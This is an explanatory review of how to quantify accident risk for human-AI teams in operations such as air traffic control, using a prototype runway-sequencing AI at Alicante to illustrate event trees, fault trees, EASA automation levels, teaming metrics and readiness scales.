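# Quantitative safety risk assessment of human-AI teams in operations

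## What the assessment has to answer

Quantitative safety risk assessment estimates how often an operation will lead to an accident and how severe the accident would be. Nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineers have used it for decades, mostly on systems whose worst accidents are too rare for their frequency to be estimated by counting. Its use on human-AI teams is newer. A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that must coordinate to complete a shared task. This definition is close to the one in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review written mainly with US military operations in mind. The person may be an air traffic controller, a pilot or a reactor operator. The assessor has to estimate how likely the person and the AI together are to cause an accident.

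### A runway sequence at Alicante

Researchers in the European project HAIKU built a prototype AI tool, the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), for the control tower at Alicante Airport in Spain. ISA proposes the order in which arriving and departing aircraft should use the airport's single runway. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) used ISA as the worked example in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*. Tower controllers have tried ISA in a full-scale simulator, but it has not gone into operation.

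A machine-learning model in ISA predicts how many seconds remain until each arriving aircraft lands, and a conventional optimisation program then works out the order. When the order changes, the affected slot numbers blink on the controller's display beside a short reason, such as a flight approaching too fast. A controller who agrees follows the new order and clears the aircraft by radio. A controller who disagrees clears a different aircraft and clicks on it, and ISA updates the sequence to match. If the controller does nothing, the blinking stops after ten seconds and the new order stays on the display.

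Stroeve and colleagues describe one way this could go wrong. An arriving aircraft is first in the sequence, and a departing aircraft is waiting at the runway entrance. ISA predicts a landing time that is too late, perhaps because its training data did not capture the actual wind, and moves the departing aircraft ahead of the arriving one. Something near the runway distracts the controller, who does not notice the change and then, after some confusion, gives a late take-off clearance in line with the display. By then the arriving aircraft is close to the runway, and its crew go around, abandoning the landing and climbing away. If nobody recognises the situation in time, the two aircraft could collide.

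### Three questions and two kinds of tree

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines risk by three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) treats these questions as the core of nuclear safety analysis. The Alicante scenario describes what can go wrong and some of the consequences, but not how likely it is.

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) models a whole operation to answer all three questions. For a nuclear plant, for example, analysts trace the sequences of events that could lead to core damage and estimate the probability of each. Some of those events are human failures, and human reliability analysis (HRA) is the group of methods for identifying them and estimating their probability. Its basic quantity is the human error probability (HEP), the chance that a person or crew fails a defined task on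 one occasion, under stated conditions. In the tower, one such task is rejecting a wrong sequence. A condition that raises or lowers the HEP, such as time pressure or display quality, is called a performance shaping factor. Many HRA methods start from a basic error probability and adjust it for these factors.

Analysts usually draw a PRA as trees. An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches wherever a person or a system can succeed or fail. Here the initiating event is a wrong sequence from ISA, and the tree has three branches. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic. In this example, ISA gives a wrong sequence once in 1,000 arrivals, the controller misses one wrong sequence in ten, and no go-around happens in time in one of every 1,000 missed cases.

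| Branch | Outcome | Probability per arrival | At 100,000 arrivals a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller rejects the wrong sequence | Normal operation | 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009 | 90 |
| Controller misses it, crew go around | Delay and extra workload | 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.999 ≈ 0.0001 | About 10 |
| Controller misses it, no go-around in time | Possible runway collision | 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0000001 | 0.01, or once in 100 years |

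In general form, the probability of the last branch is

P(W) × P(M | W) × P(N | W and M)

where W is a wrong sequence, M is a miss by the controller and N is the absence of a timely go-around. The vertical bar means "given that". Each factor depends on what has already happened, so the last one has to be the chance of no go-around after a late and confused clearance, which may well be higher than the chance on an ordinary approach.

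A fault tree works backward from one failure to its causes. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough to cause the failure. The controller might not notice the change (say 0.05), notice it and wrongly agree (0.03), or notice it and correct it too late (0.02). These cases are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to the 0.1 in the event tree. An AND gate joins causes that must all be present for the failure to happen. For example, Stroeve and colleagues recommend that ISA's developers add an indicator of how certain each proposal is. A wrong sequence would then reach the controller without a warning only if the prediction was wrong and the indicator failed to flag it. If the indicator missed one wrong prediction in five, the probability of this would be 0.001 × 0.2, or 0.0002. Multiplying assumes that the two failures are independent, which is doubtful if the prediction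 and the indicator use the same training data.

One objection to using such trees for AI at all is that a modern neural network has no parts comparable to a power grid's generators, lines and breakers, which have known failure rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and adds that an advanced AI system can produce failure paths that no standard diagram contains. The paper is about general-purpose AI, and the objection has much less force against ISA, which predicts one quantity and passes it to an ordinary optimiser. An analyst can treat ISA as a single box with an error frequency and draw the tree around it. That would be much harder for an assistant that could give any advice in any words.

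### What the human still decides

The shape of the tree depends on how much the AI does. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out a scale for this, based on the authority the human keeps, in its March 2024 guidance on machine learning.

| Level | What the AI does | What the human still decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Gathers, organises or analyses information | Everything: what the information means and what to do |
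| 1B, assistance | Supports the choice between courses of action | Which course to take |
| 2A, cooperation | Carries out actions, and may select them, under the human's direction | Whether each decision stands; the human can check all of them and step in at any action |
| 2B, collaboration | Takes some decisions and acts on them, with tasks shifting between the two in real time | The human's own share of the decisions, and whether to step in at any action |
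| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts | Whether to override, after an alert, to keep the operation safe |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts | Nothing during the operation |

In EASA's examples, a pilot who confirms or changes a suggested radio frequency works at level 1B. An automatic landing that the pilot can still break off is level 2A, and a virtual co-pilot that shares tasks and talks with the human pilot is level 2B. At level 3A, one operator might supervise a fleet of drones and end a single drone's flight after an alert.

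Each step changes which human failure the assessor puts in the tree. At 1B, it is a poor choice between options. At 2B, it may be a failure to interrupt something the AI is already doing, and at 3A, it may be a failure to respond to an alert after a long quiet period. At 3B, the tree has no branch for an operator.

Stroeve and colleagues place ISA at 2A, though the classification takes some judgement. EASA distinguishes 1B from 2A mainly by who carries out the action. The Alicante controller gives every clearance by voice, which looks like 1B, but the display adopts the new sequence without anyone's consent, which looks like 2A. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt. The level matters less to a risk model than the ten-second rule behind it, because under that rule the display counts a distracted controller as having accepted the change.

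The scheme is still developing. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft for comment that extends the guidance to level 3. In a September paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) listed a level 0 for automated information processing that has no direct user and no link to a decision. The same month, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving toward requirements specific to each aviation domain.

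### Why two accuracy scores do not give the team's risk

Testing the AI and the human separately and multiplying their error rates gives the team's error rate only if the human catches the AI's mistakes as reliably as they avoid their own. Suppose that ISA's sequence is wrong once in 1,000 times and that controllers who sequence by hand make a similar error once in 100. The product is one in 100,000. If controllers miss one in ten of ISA's wrong sequences, as in the event tree above, the team fails once in 10,000 times, which is ten times as often.

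There is reason to expect some effect of this kind. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to take the lack of one as a sign that nothing is wrong, without checking other evidence. Stroeve and colleagues list possible overreliance on ISA among its uncertain negative factors. They also recommend refresher training and occasional work without ISA so that controllers keep their skills. This implies that a score from before the tool was introduced may not hold a few years later.

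The AI can also lower the risk. When an arrival is coming in too fast, ISA can detect it farther out than a controller normally would, and controllers in the trials valued ISA as an extra safety net. A model that counted only ISA's errors would overstate the risk because it would leave out the conflicts ISA prevents.

The controller also influences the AI, because ISA recalculates after every override. Overrides can be good or bad. In a second scenario from Stroeve and colleagues, ISA moves an arrival ahead of a departure, and the controller, who thinks there is time, clears the departure anyway. The arriving crew may have to go around if ISA was right, but the controller has saved a runway slot if ISA was wrong. An assessor can therefore learn little about safety from how often controllers accept ISA's advice without also knowing how often the advice was right.

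The accident rate also depends on the operation's other barriers, so it is not the same as the pair's error rate, even if that error rate is correct. At Alicante, the arriving crew can still abort the landing and go around, whatever the controller and ISA have done. In line with this wider view, European air traffic rules define a functional system as a combination of procedures, people and equipment.

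The National Academies go further and state that a team's performance cannot be broken down into individual performances. The event tree does not add up individual scores, though a strict reading of this statement would rule it out too. The tree's factor P(M | W), the chance that a controller working with ISA misses a wrong sequence from ISA, already includes the effect of one on the other. The objection does apply to how P(M | W) is estimated, because tests of controllers alone or ISA alone cannot supply it.

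Some researchers object to the word "team", although the choice of term does not change the probabilities being assessed. The National Academies cite Ben Shneiderman, who prefers terms such as "supertools" because talk of teammates may mislead users about what a machine can do. The committee kept "team" because it emphasizes interdependence, but rejected any suggestion that the human and the AI have equal authority or responsibility.

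### Risk, scores, colours and checklists

A quantified risk consists of a harm, a frequency or probability, and a unit of exposure. The unit may be a flight, a year or a demand (an occasion when a safety function has to work). For the same operation, the invented Alicante figures give one possible collision in 10 million arrivals, in 100 years, or in 10,000 wrong sequences. If traffic doubled and nothing else changed, the yearly frequency would double and the other two figures would stay the same.

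Several other results can look like a risk without being one.

The most common measure of an AI system is a performance score. Bye remarks that AI engineers may speak of correct answers 94% of the time, while nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. An error rate of 6% is 60,000 times as high, but the two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first counts wrong answers and the second counts failures of a function on which safety depends. To estimate the failure rate from the score, an assessor needs to know how often operators ask the AI, what they do with a wrong answer and which safety systems back them up.

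A risk matrix is a grid of severity against likelihood in which each cell has a colour, typically green for acceptable, orange for tolerable and red for unacceptable. Stroeve and colleagues use the same three colours to rate ISA. On safety, they could not rule out any of the three for the first prototype, but they narrowed the rating to green or orange for the final one. This rating is useful to a design team, but it doesn't give a collision probability that could be multiplied by the number of flights to estimate how many collisions to expect.

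Compliance with design requirements is a separate question. In a one-day meeting, the design team and human factors specialists checked ISA against 95 requirements and marked each as met, not met or still to be developed. Meeting more of them probably makes a controller's errors less frequent, but the list can't be used to estimate by how much. In its September paper, EASA advises authorities to consider its themes for trustworthy AI together rather than as separate checklists, and warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

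### Are the probabilities known well enough?

The central question is whether anyone knows the team's probabilities well enough to use them, and answering it is harder than drawing the tree.

In the Alicante example, suppose the controller's chance of missing a wrong sequence could lie anywhere between 0.01 and 0.5. The probability of a possible collision would then lie between one in 100 million and one in 2 million arrivals, a 50-fold range. If the regulator's limit falls outside that range, the estimate is good enough to decide the matter; otherwise, the assessor needs better data or a different design. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend estimating in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, where there is little or no historical data. Such bands reflect the uncertainty, but they too settle the decision only when the limit falls outside the band.

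The AI's own error frequency, the first factor in the tree, is no easier to obtain. Established practice does not usually supply it. EASA notes that aviation safety assessments normally treat only hardware as failing at random and do not quantify software reliability, relying instead on disciplined development to keep errors out. ISA's developers trained its landing-time model on about 1,000 hours of simulator sessions, containing roughly 10,000 landings, so its error rate in real winds, or with a military aircraft on an unusual approach, is unknown.

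Bye put these open questions to the nuclear PRA community in July 2026. Can analysts use traditional HRA methods for the human part? Can they analyse the AI by itself, or should they analyse the human and the AI as one system? In terms of the tree, the first question is whether analysts can estimate P(M | W) with existing methods when the information the operator must doubt comes from an AI. The second is whether they can estimate P(W) and P(M | W) in separate studies or have to estimate them together.

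## What human-AI teaming research supplies to a risk model

Human-AI teaming research studies people and AI systems together, so it is the natural place to look for P(M | W), the chance that a controller misses a wrong sequence from ISA. In 2022 it offered few numbers. The National Academies committee found some work describing the factors that matter in such teams, but none that had developed computational models or quantified the factors' relative importance. An assessor could learn from this work that trust and display design affect a controller's errors, but not how much a better display would reduce the error probability.

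The committee advised modellers to build on existing approaches to modelling human-automation interaction. It wanted models that could predict the value of different team compositions, interfaces and ways of sharing knowledge.

### Fifty-seven research objectives

The committee, which worked for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, set out 57 research objectives in nine groups. Transparency, interaction, and development and testing have nine objectives each. Situation awareness has seven, trust and training have six each, bias has five, team effectiveness has four and team processes have two.

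The committee divided the objectives into three time bands: near term (1–5 years), mid term (6–10 years) and far term (11–15 years). Counted from 2022, these end in 2027, 2032 and 2037. The near-term band covers the most accessible and foundational needs, and the later ones cover more advanced goals. The committee did not fully rank the objectives because it considered them all important. The bands are a proposed order of work, so an assessor can't infer from an objective's band that anyone has met it.

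The four team-effectiveness objectives come closest to what a risk model needs.

| Objective | What researchers would measure or build | Input it could inform | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1, team effectiveness metrics | How well the AI helps to coordinate linked tasks and adjusts its role | Dependence between human and AI failures | An agreed metric, and data on how often both fail together at different scores |
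| 2-2, uncertainty resolution | The time the AI needs to resolve uncertainty, divided by the time available | Response time | The spread of human and AI times in difficult cases, and a check that the AI was right |
| 2-3, over-promise rate | The share of task situations in which the AI falls short of expectations | Probability of a wrong AI output; a shaping factor for how carefully people check | Separate counts of dangerous failures, including unnoticed ones |
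| 2-4, predictive team models | Computational models of performance in routine and failure conditions | Probability of a missed AI error | Models for the operation in question, and data to check them against |

Objective 2-1 uses "dependencies" to mean tasks that have to fit in with other tasks, whereas dependence in a risk model means that one failure makes another more likely. Linked tasks can create this kind of dependence by letting an error spread, for example when a ground controller starts moving aircraft to match a sequence that the tower controller has not noticed is wrong. The committee also wants researchers to follow performance over shifts and software updates, which matters to an assessor because a probability measured in the first week may not hold after an update.

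Objective 2-4 would help an assessor most, since a valid model of the team could estimate P(M | W) directly. The committee asks that such models cover both normal events and events outside the AI's training data, though modellers also have the least data on the latter. A later section covers the simulation models analysts use for this purpose.

### The two ratios on an invented example

Objective 2-2 concerns the time an AI system needs to resolve uncertainty about the situation, its role, or its role in a changed plan. The committee recommends dividing this time by the time available and making the ratio as small as possible. In a footnote, it sets the maximum acceptable ratio at much less than 1.0 but gives no exact value.

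Suppose the wind changes at Alicante and ISA takes 12 seconds to settle on a new sequence. The ratio is 12/60, or 0.2, if the controller has to act within 60 seconds, and 12/15, or 0.8, if the controller has only 15 seconds.

A low ratio does not guarantee enough time for the person. Suppose that the controller needs 10 seconds to notice a change, check it and speak. When ISA uses 12 of 60 seconds, 48 seconds remain, which is ample. When ISA uses 2 of 10 seconds, the ratio is again 0.2, but only 8 seconds remain and the controller is too late. A risk model therefore needs the times themselves:

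P(too late) = P(T_AI + T_human > T_available)

If researchers fed 200 wrong sequences into a simulator, and in six of them the controller noticed the error but ran out of time, the estimated probability of a late correction would be 6/200, or 0.03. This estimate could replace the invented 0.02 in the earlier fault tree.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether the AI was right. In the Alicante scenario, ISA could choose the wrong landing time within two seconds and still get an excellent score.

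The over-promise rate in objective 2-3 is the number and variety of situations in which the AI does not meet expectations, as a fraction of all relevant task situations. The committee gives no rule for combining number and variety, so this example only counts cases. Suppose ISA handles 400 sequence changes in a simulator and falls short of the controllers' expectations in 12. The over-promise rate is 12/400, or 0.03. In nine of the 12 cases, ISA only wastes runway time, and in the other three it puts the wrong aircraft first. The dangerous cases make up 3/400, or 0.0075, of the changes, and only this figure resembles P(W), the probability of a wrong sequence.

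Suppose four of the 12 disappointments involved military aircraft, and the airport tells its controllers not to rely on ISA for these. The rate falls to 8/400, or 0.02, although the software is the same. The committee accepts this kind of improvement because it wants trust to match what the system can do. In the risk model, P(W) has not changed. P(M | W) may have fallen if the warned controllers now check military arrivals more carefully, but someone would have to measure that separately.

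The rate also depends on who counts the disappointments. If controllers report them, the rate leaves out every wrong sequence that nobody noticed, and those are the cases that can lead to a collision.

### Trust, situation awareness, mental models and transparency

Most teaming studies don't measure failures. The National Academies committee reviewed the main measures but gave no method for converting their scores into failure probabilities. An assessor who wants to use such a score as a performance shaping factor needs a study that records the score and the missed AI errors in the same trials.

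Researchers usually measure trust with rating scales, which differ in their questions and number of points. Suppose controllers with high trust scores miss 12 of 60 wrong sequences (a probability of 0.2) and those with low scores miss 3 of 60 (0.05). This suggests a shaping factor of four. Before using this factor, the assessor would have to rule out other causes. If the trusting controllers were also less experienced, experience would account for part of the factor. The assessor would also need to know how often each group rejected correct sequences, because a distrustful controller may catch more of ISA's errors but also dismiss more of its warnings about fast arrivals.

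Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. In the best-known method for measuring it, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, researchers freeze a simulation and question the operator about it. The committee regards measures of situation awareness and workload as extensively studied and validated for human-automation interaction. An overall score is still hard to use in a risk model, since a controller can answer nine questions out of ten correctly and not know which aircraft is first. A single well-chosen question is more useful, such as asking which aircraft is now first just after ISA changes the order. The share of wrong answers roughly estimates the chance that a controller does not notice the change. The estimate is probably too high, because some controllers who answered wrongly would have noticed a few seconds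 later.

A shared mental model is a team's common understanding of its work. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) divides it into a task model, which covers goals and processes, and a team model, which covers roles and expectations. Researchers assess people's mental models of an AI system by interviewing them or asking them to think aloud, explain the system in their own words, or predict what it will do. Prediction is the most relevant method for a risk assessor, because a controller who can predict that ISA will misjudge an unusual military approach is better placed to reject the result. However, a controller who predicts the error in a quiet room may still fail to reject the result in a busy tower.

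Researchers often measure transparency with a questionnaire on explanation satisfaction, which records how well people feel they understand the system. Another measure adapts the situation awareness technique to test the quality of an explanation. Neither measures whether people catch more errors, and it is uncertain whether explanations help or hinder them. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes how detailed explanations can add to a person's mental load and so strengthen automation bias. If an assessor lowers the probability of a missed error because a system explains itself, the change could be in the wrong direction.

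Two other measures need less conversion. Out-of-the-loop recovery time is how long a person takes to regain control when the automation reaches its limits, and it can enter a risk model as a response time. Communication records can reveal dependence between human and AI communication failures. In a 2018 experiment that the committee cites, an AI teammate was less proactive than human teammates in passing on information. Over time the people on its team became less proactive too, and coordination suffered. Treating the two kinds of failure as independent would leave out this effect.

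In objective 10-8, the committee asks researchers to establish whether the competing measures of trust, mental models and explanation quality are reliable and valid, and ideally to agree on a common set. The committee also asks for ways to measure how AI biases human decisions. That work would be directly relevant to P(M | W), but researchers would need to count missed errors as well as report scores.

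### Why meeting a requirement yields no probability

Regulators and designers have turned much of this research into requirements. EASA's objectives for human-AI teaming depend on the level of AI, and *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025) describes how levels 2A and 2B differ. At level 2A, the AI follows a task allocation fixed in advance. At level 2B, where tasks can shift during the operation, the human and the AI also need a shared understanding of the situation, so communication becomes essential.

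This distinction affects the structure of the risk model. At level 2A, the analyst can list who does which task before drawing the tree. At level 2B, the division of tasks can itself go wrong, for example when the pilot and the AI each act as if the other were watching the fuel.

Kirwan's set has 165 requirements in eight areas, and 51 of them also appear in EASA's guidance. It is broader than EASA's because it also covers matters such as staffing, training and well-being. The largest area, with 44 requirements, is sense-making, which includes shared situation awareness, explainability and abnormal events. Reviewers applied the set to three prototypes, typically spending a full day with each design team.

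One of these prototypes, FOCUS, helps a lone pilot startled by an event such as a lightning strike. It detects the reaction from signals such as heart rate and breathing, tracks the pilot's eyes and highlights the instrument that needs attention. The review raised 27 issues for the design team, including how to show whether the AI support is on and whether its highlighting could interfere with other alerts. An assessor can use such issues as candidates for the fault tree. The design teams found the reviews useful, but the reviews give no estimate of how many errors a design prevents, and neither does the compliance check on ISA.

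To turn a met requirement into a change in probability, an assessor needs the error probability without the feature, the size of the feature's effect, and the way it combines with other features. Suppose controllers miss one wrong sequence in ten, and an alert sound or a certainty indicator would each halve this to 0.05 if used alone. If a system has both, a reviewer with a checklist would mark both requirements as met, but the error probability depends on how the features combine. If their effects are independent, it falls to 0.025. If both work only by making the controller look at the same part of the display, the second may add nothing and the probability stays at 0.05.

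Kirwan also identifies two gaps in hazard analysts' knowledge. They know general ways in which AI can fail, but not when a particular type of AI, with its own data and operating context, is likely to fail in each way. They know even less about how people and AI fail together. "Complacency" is a catch-all term, and nobody can yet predict from a system's design when complacency will occur. Kirwan suggests that studying this may take simulations lasting months instead of days or weeks.

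### What newer reviews change

Since 2022, researchers have published more numbers on how well people and AI perform together. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) and *Confirmation bias* (2025) both draw on a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* reports that people and AI together performed significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. *Confirmation bias* adds that the losses came in decision tasks, while content creation showed gains. It also reports that the experiments from 2022–23 showed no overall effect. When humans alone outperformed AI alone, the combination tended to outperform both.

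A human-AI team can do worse than the better of its two members and still do better than today's operation. In one case from the meta-analysis, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. For a tower that will always have a controller, the relevant comparison is with the controller alone, and by that standard the team in this case was an improvement.

The same figures show how little an accuracy score reveals about missed errors. Suppose that each question in that task had two possible answers. The team is then wrong either when the person accepts a wrong answer from the AI or when the person overturns a right one:

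0.31 = 0.27 × m + 0.73 × s

Here m is the chance that a person accepts a wrong answer from the AI, and s is the chance that they overturn a right one. The published accuracies are consistent with people accepting half of the AI's wrong answers and overturning 24% of its right ones, but also with people accepting every wrong answer and overturning about 5% of the right ones. If researchers reported separately how often people accepted the AI's right and wrong answers, the data would give m directly for that task.

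The tasks studied are often unlike operational work. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) analysed 54 experiments from papers dated before April 2025. In 34 of them, one person worked with one AI. The most common human role was to accept or reject a recommendation and make the final decision, much as the Alicante controller does. But games were the most common application, with ten papers, followed by classification with eight. Aviation, military and space applications together had seven, including an emergency landing and a moon-landing game. A controller who sees one wrong sequence in 1,000 may check the AI less carefully than people in an image-classification experiment, who may see an error every few minutes.

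Hughes and Habli searched for the phrase "human-AI team", so their counts leave out studies of automation and decision support that use other terms. They also set aside 111 papers that used the phrase only to refer to the performance of a system that includes humans and AI, without describing the set-up further. An assessor could not match such a paper to an operation, even if its figures were precise.

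It is harder to establish whether the participants were novices or professionals. Hughes and Habli's overview lists each experiment's application, team size, setting, goal and task, but not the participants' professional experience. Chen and colleagues note that an earlier review of 76 studies found that most took place in laboratories. Some research does involve professionals. Licensed pilots and controllers tried the HAIKU prototypes in simulators, and medical studies have used practising clinicians. Even if an AI system is as accurate as professionals in a test, it may not be in use. The National Academies describe a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand.

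Combining studies gives a larger sample, but the studies may not measure the same thing. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, read 86 papers in full to see whether they could support the same claims. Of 74 papers that had looked like direct evidence on human-AI teams from their titles and abstracts, 36 turned out not to be. One study had endoscopists review videos with AI advice, and another had physicians and nurses work in simulated four-person intensive care teams with an AI agent. Only the second shows how clinicians coordinate with each other, so a failure rate pooled from the two would not describe either setting.

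Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output, which matters for dependence between people's errors. A second controller's check on the first is less independent if both have seen ISA's sequence, because they may make the same mistake. Shi and colleagues chose their papers to cover varied arrangements, so the proportions do not describe the whole field. Classifying the papers also took judgement, and pairs of coders initially agreed on the type of human arrangement in only 9 of 16 and 7 of 15 papers in the overlapping samples.

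This research also supplies quantitative models, mostly of one person. Chen and colleagues discuss instance-based learning, in which a simulated person decides by recalling similar past cases and their results. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, observe that such theories explain how an individual learns from an AI's outputs better than they explain how team members come to share an understanding. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 model of a single human overseer. A model of one person could still be enough for ISA, where one controller makes the decision, if researchers fitted it to controllers and to realistic error rates.

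Other recent work is conceptual. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a research agenda for forming, coordinating, maintaining and training teams. Ahmed and colleagues model how six groups of risks, such as misplaced trust and loss of skill, can lead to one another, and offer the model for future testing. An analyst could use it to look for dependence between failures, but would need to get the probabilities from another source.

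The 2022 judgment therefore needs narrowing, because researchers have since quantified average team performance and some conditions that raise or lower it, such as the type of task and whether the human or the AI is better at it. But these reviews do not provide general weights for trust, awareness, shared mental models and transparency that an assessor could apply to a new operation.

More capable AI may make such weights harder to obtain. Lou and colleagues argue that when developers update the model, tools or memory of agentic AI (systems that plan and act over many steps), its behaviour can change between uses. Repeated interaction may then make a misunderstanding worse instead of correcting it. ISA has a much narrower task, so its assessor can test a fixed version. For an agentic assistant, the assessor would have to record the version, tools and memory settings behind every estimate,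 and show that the estimate still applied after any of these changed.

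## What readiness levels tell an assessor

Published research gives few general numbers, so the assessor of a new system relies mainly on data about that system. How much data can exist depends on how far the system has been developed, which engineers usually describe with readiness levels. A design on paper has no error record, while a tool that controllers have used for two years has one, even if nobody has analysed it.

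### Two nine-step scales

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) describe how mature a technology is, from basic principles at level 1 to proven use at level 9. NASA created the scale in the 1970s and formalised it in 1989.

Human readiness levels (HRLs) describe how ready a technology is for its intended users in its intended setting. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (2021), a draft of the standard ANSI/HFES 400, presents these levels. The American National Standards Institute approved the standard in September 2021. The US Department of Defense adopted it in 2025, as its research and engineering office announced in *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025).

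The second scale is meant to expose problems that a TRL does not cover. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2022) describes one such case, in which the US Army found that one of its systems had incomplete task analyses, poor usability in key functions and no requirement that soldiers be able to carry it.

| Stage | Level | Technology (TRL) | Human use (HRL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 1 | Basic principles | Basic principles of human performance and behaviour |
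| Research | 2 | A concept or application | Human-centred concepts and guidelines |
| Research | 3 | Proof of concept for critical functions | Requirements for supporting human performance |
| Demonstration | 4 | Working components in a laboratory | Models and part-task tests of design options |
| Demonstration | 5 | Working components in a relevant environment | Prototype trials in realistic part-task simulations |
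| Demonstration | 6 | Prototype in a relevant environment | Mature design, tried in a high-fidelity simulation or the real setting |
| Operation | 7 | Prototype in the operational environment | Verified design in the operational environment, with representative users |
| Operation | 8 | Complete and qualified system | Approved design, after tests of the complete system in mission operations |
| Operation | 9 | Success in real operations | Success in real operations, with systematic monitoring of human performance |

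In a part-task test, users do only parts of the work, and not necessarily in the order they would in a real operation.

Despite its name, an HRL rates the technology, not the people using it, and the standard leaves out operators' current physical and mental condition. A controller's tiredness may well raise the probability of error, but it does not lower the tool's HRL, so the assessor has to include it separately as a performance shaping factor.

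### Why the two levels should stay aligned

The committee behind the standard matched the scales level for level because early technical decisions, such as what a display can show, limit what designers can later do for the user. The draft cites 1990s studies that found that projects commit about 70% of a system's lifetime costs by the detailed design phase, and that a change can cost 60 to 100 times as much once the design is final.

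If the HRL lags behind the TRL, the draft rates the risk to the programme by the size of the gap. Up to TRL 5, a lag of one level is a moderate risk, two levels a high risk, and three or more a very high risk. From TRL 6, a lag of one level is a high risk and two a very high risk, because engineers largely freeze the design at TRL 7. These boundaries are matters of judgement, and the draft is slightly inconsistent about them, since its chart marks a one-level lag at TRL 6 as only medium.

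In early development, it is often harmless for the human readiness level (HRL) to be ahead of the technology readiness level (TRL). A software team can reach HRL 4 or 5 by testing mock-ups with users while the software is still at TRL 2 or 3. However, HRL 7 and above require operational hardware and software.

These ratings describe the programme and can't be used as accident probabilities. But a gap between the technology readiness level (TRL) and the human readiness level (HRL) suggests which factor in a risk model lacks data. Suppose a sequencing tool is at TRL 6 and HRL 3. Its developers may know fairly well how often its sequences are wrong, which is P(W). But no representative controller has used it yet, so nobody can have measured P(M | W), the chance of missing a wrong sequence. If the HRL is higher than the TRL, controllers may have worked with a mock-up whose errors a researcher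 invented, and they may be better or worse at catching the real tool's errors.

A low HRL can also mean poor records. Johnsen and Aminoff (2024), in *Use of ANSI/HFES Human Readiness Level to Ensure Safety in Automation*, assessed an autonomous ferry project that had reached TRL 4–5 but only partly met HRLs 1 and 2, which is a high or very high risk on the standard's chart. The team had done extensive work on human factors but had not documented it systematically or matched it to the levels. Johnsen and Aminoff filled the gaps by, for example, listing possible errors by the remote operators and choosing measures of workload and situation awareness. An assessor can rely little on undocumented tests, because nobody can check who took part or what went wrong.

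There is little evidence that the human readiness level (HRL) scale improves safety. *Systematic Approach to Assessing the Readiness of a Technology* (Austrian, Sawyer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed publications from 2010 to 2022 for the US Federal Aviation Administration. It found 14 case studies, all of which applied the scale in hindsight, and no organisation that had used it throughout a large acquisition programme. It also assumes that human and technology readiness levels need not advance equally, and that human readiness can stall or fall back during development.

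### From hazards to measured rates

Neither scale assigns probabilities to its levels, but each level implies certain evidence, and this limits what an assessor can estimate.

By the end of the research stage, a team should have a task analysis, a provisional division of work between people and machine, and a list of critical human performance issues. Under the standard, experts should also study errors on older or comparable systems through interviews, observation and issue reports. This is enough to identify hazards and draw the branches of an event tree. An error rate from an older system may suggest a starting range, but the equipment was different and the work may have been too.

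An assumed failure rate can still be useful this early if the team treats it as a target. Stroeve and colleagues explain that if a risk model gives an acceptable result with that rate, the rate can become a design requirement. In a model of the Alicante tower, for instance, the assumption that controllers miss at most one wrong sequence in ten could become a requirement, but it is not evidence about controllers until someone tests it.

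Evidence from the demonstration stage can support rough ranges, but its quality changes considerably between levels 4 and 6. At HRL 4, the display may be a static picture, and the participants may be college students or members of the design team. From HRL 5, participants must be independent of the design team and more like the intended users. At HRL 6, fully representative users work with a functional prototype across the full range of tasks, including emergencies. The emphasis also moves from opinions to objective measures.

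Even a realistic simulation may contain few of the events that matter. If a tool gives a wrong sequence once in 1,000 arrivals, a session with 50 arrivals has about a 95% chance of containing none. Unless the researchers insert errors, the session may provide good data on workload and response times but none on missed errors.

Measured rates become possible at the operation stage. At HRL 7, experts repeat their tests with the final development version in the operational environment, and at HRL 8 with the production version. At HRL 9, they monitor the system in service through automatic records, field observation, surveys and accident reports.

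Field records provide rates for frequent events sooner than for rare ones. In the earlier Alicante example, controllers would miss about ten of roughly 100 wrong sequences a year. After a year or two, an assessor could estimate P(W) and P(M | W) from records if someone compared the predicted landing times with the actual ones. A missed sequence without a timely go-around would occur only about once in 100 years, so the assessor would still need a model for the last factor, even at level 9.

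### Which methods apply when

Stroeve and colleagues list 15 assessment methods and the readiness levels and levels of automation each applies to. The eight below are the most relevant to operational safety.

| Method | What the team does | Levels | What it can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security scanning | Works through a broad set of safety topics | TRL and HRL 1–6 | Points that need attention |
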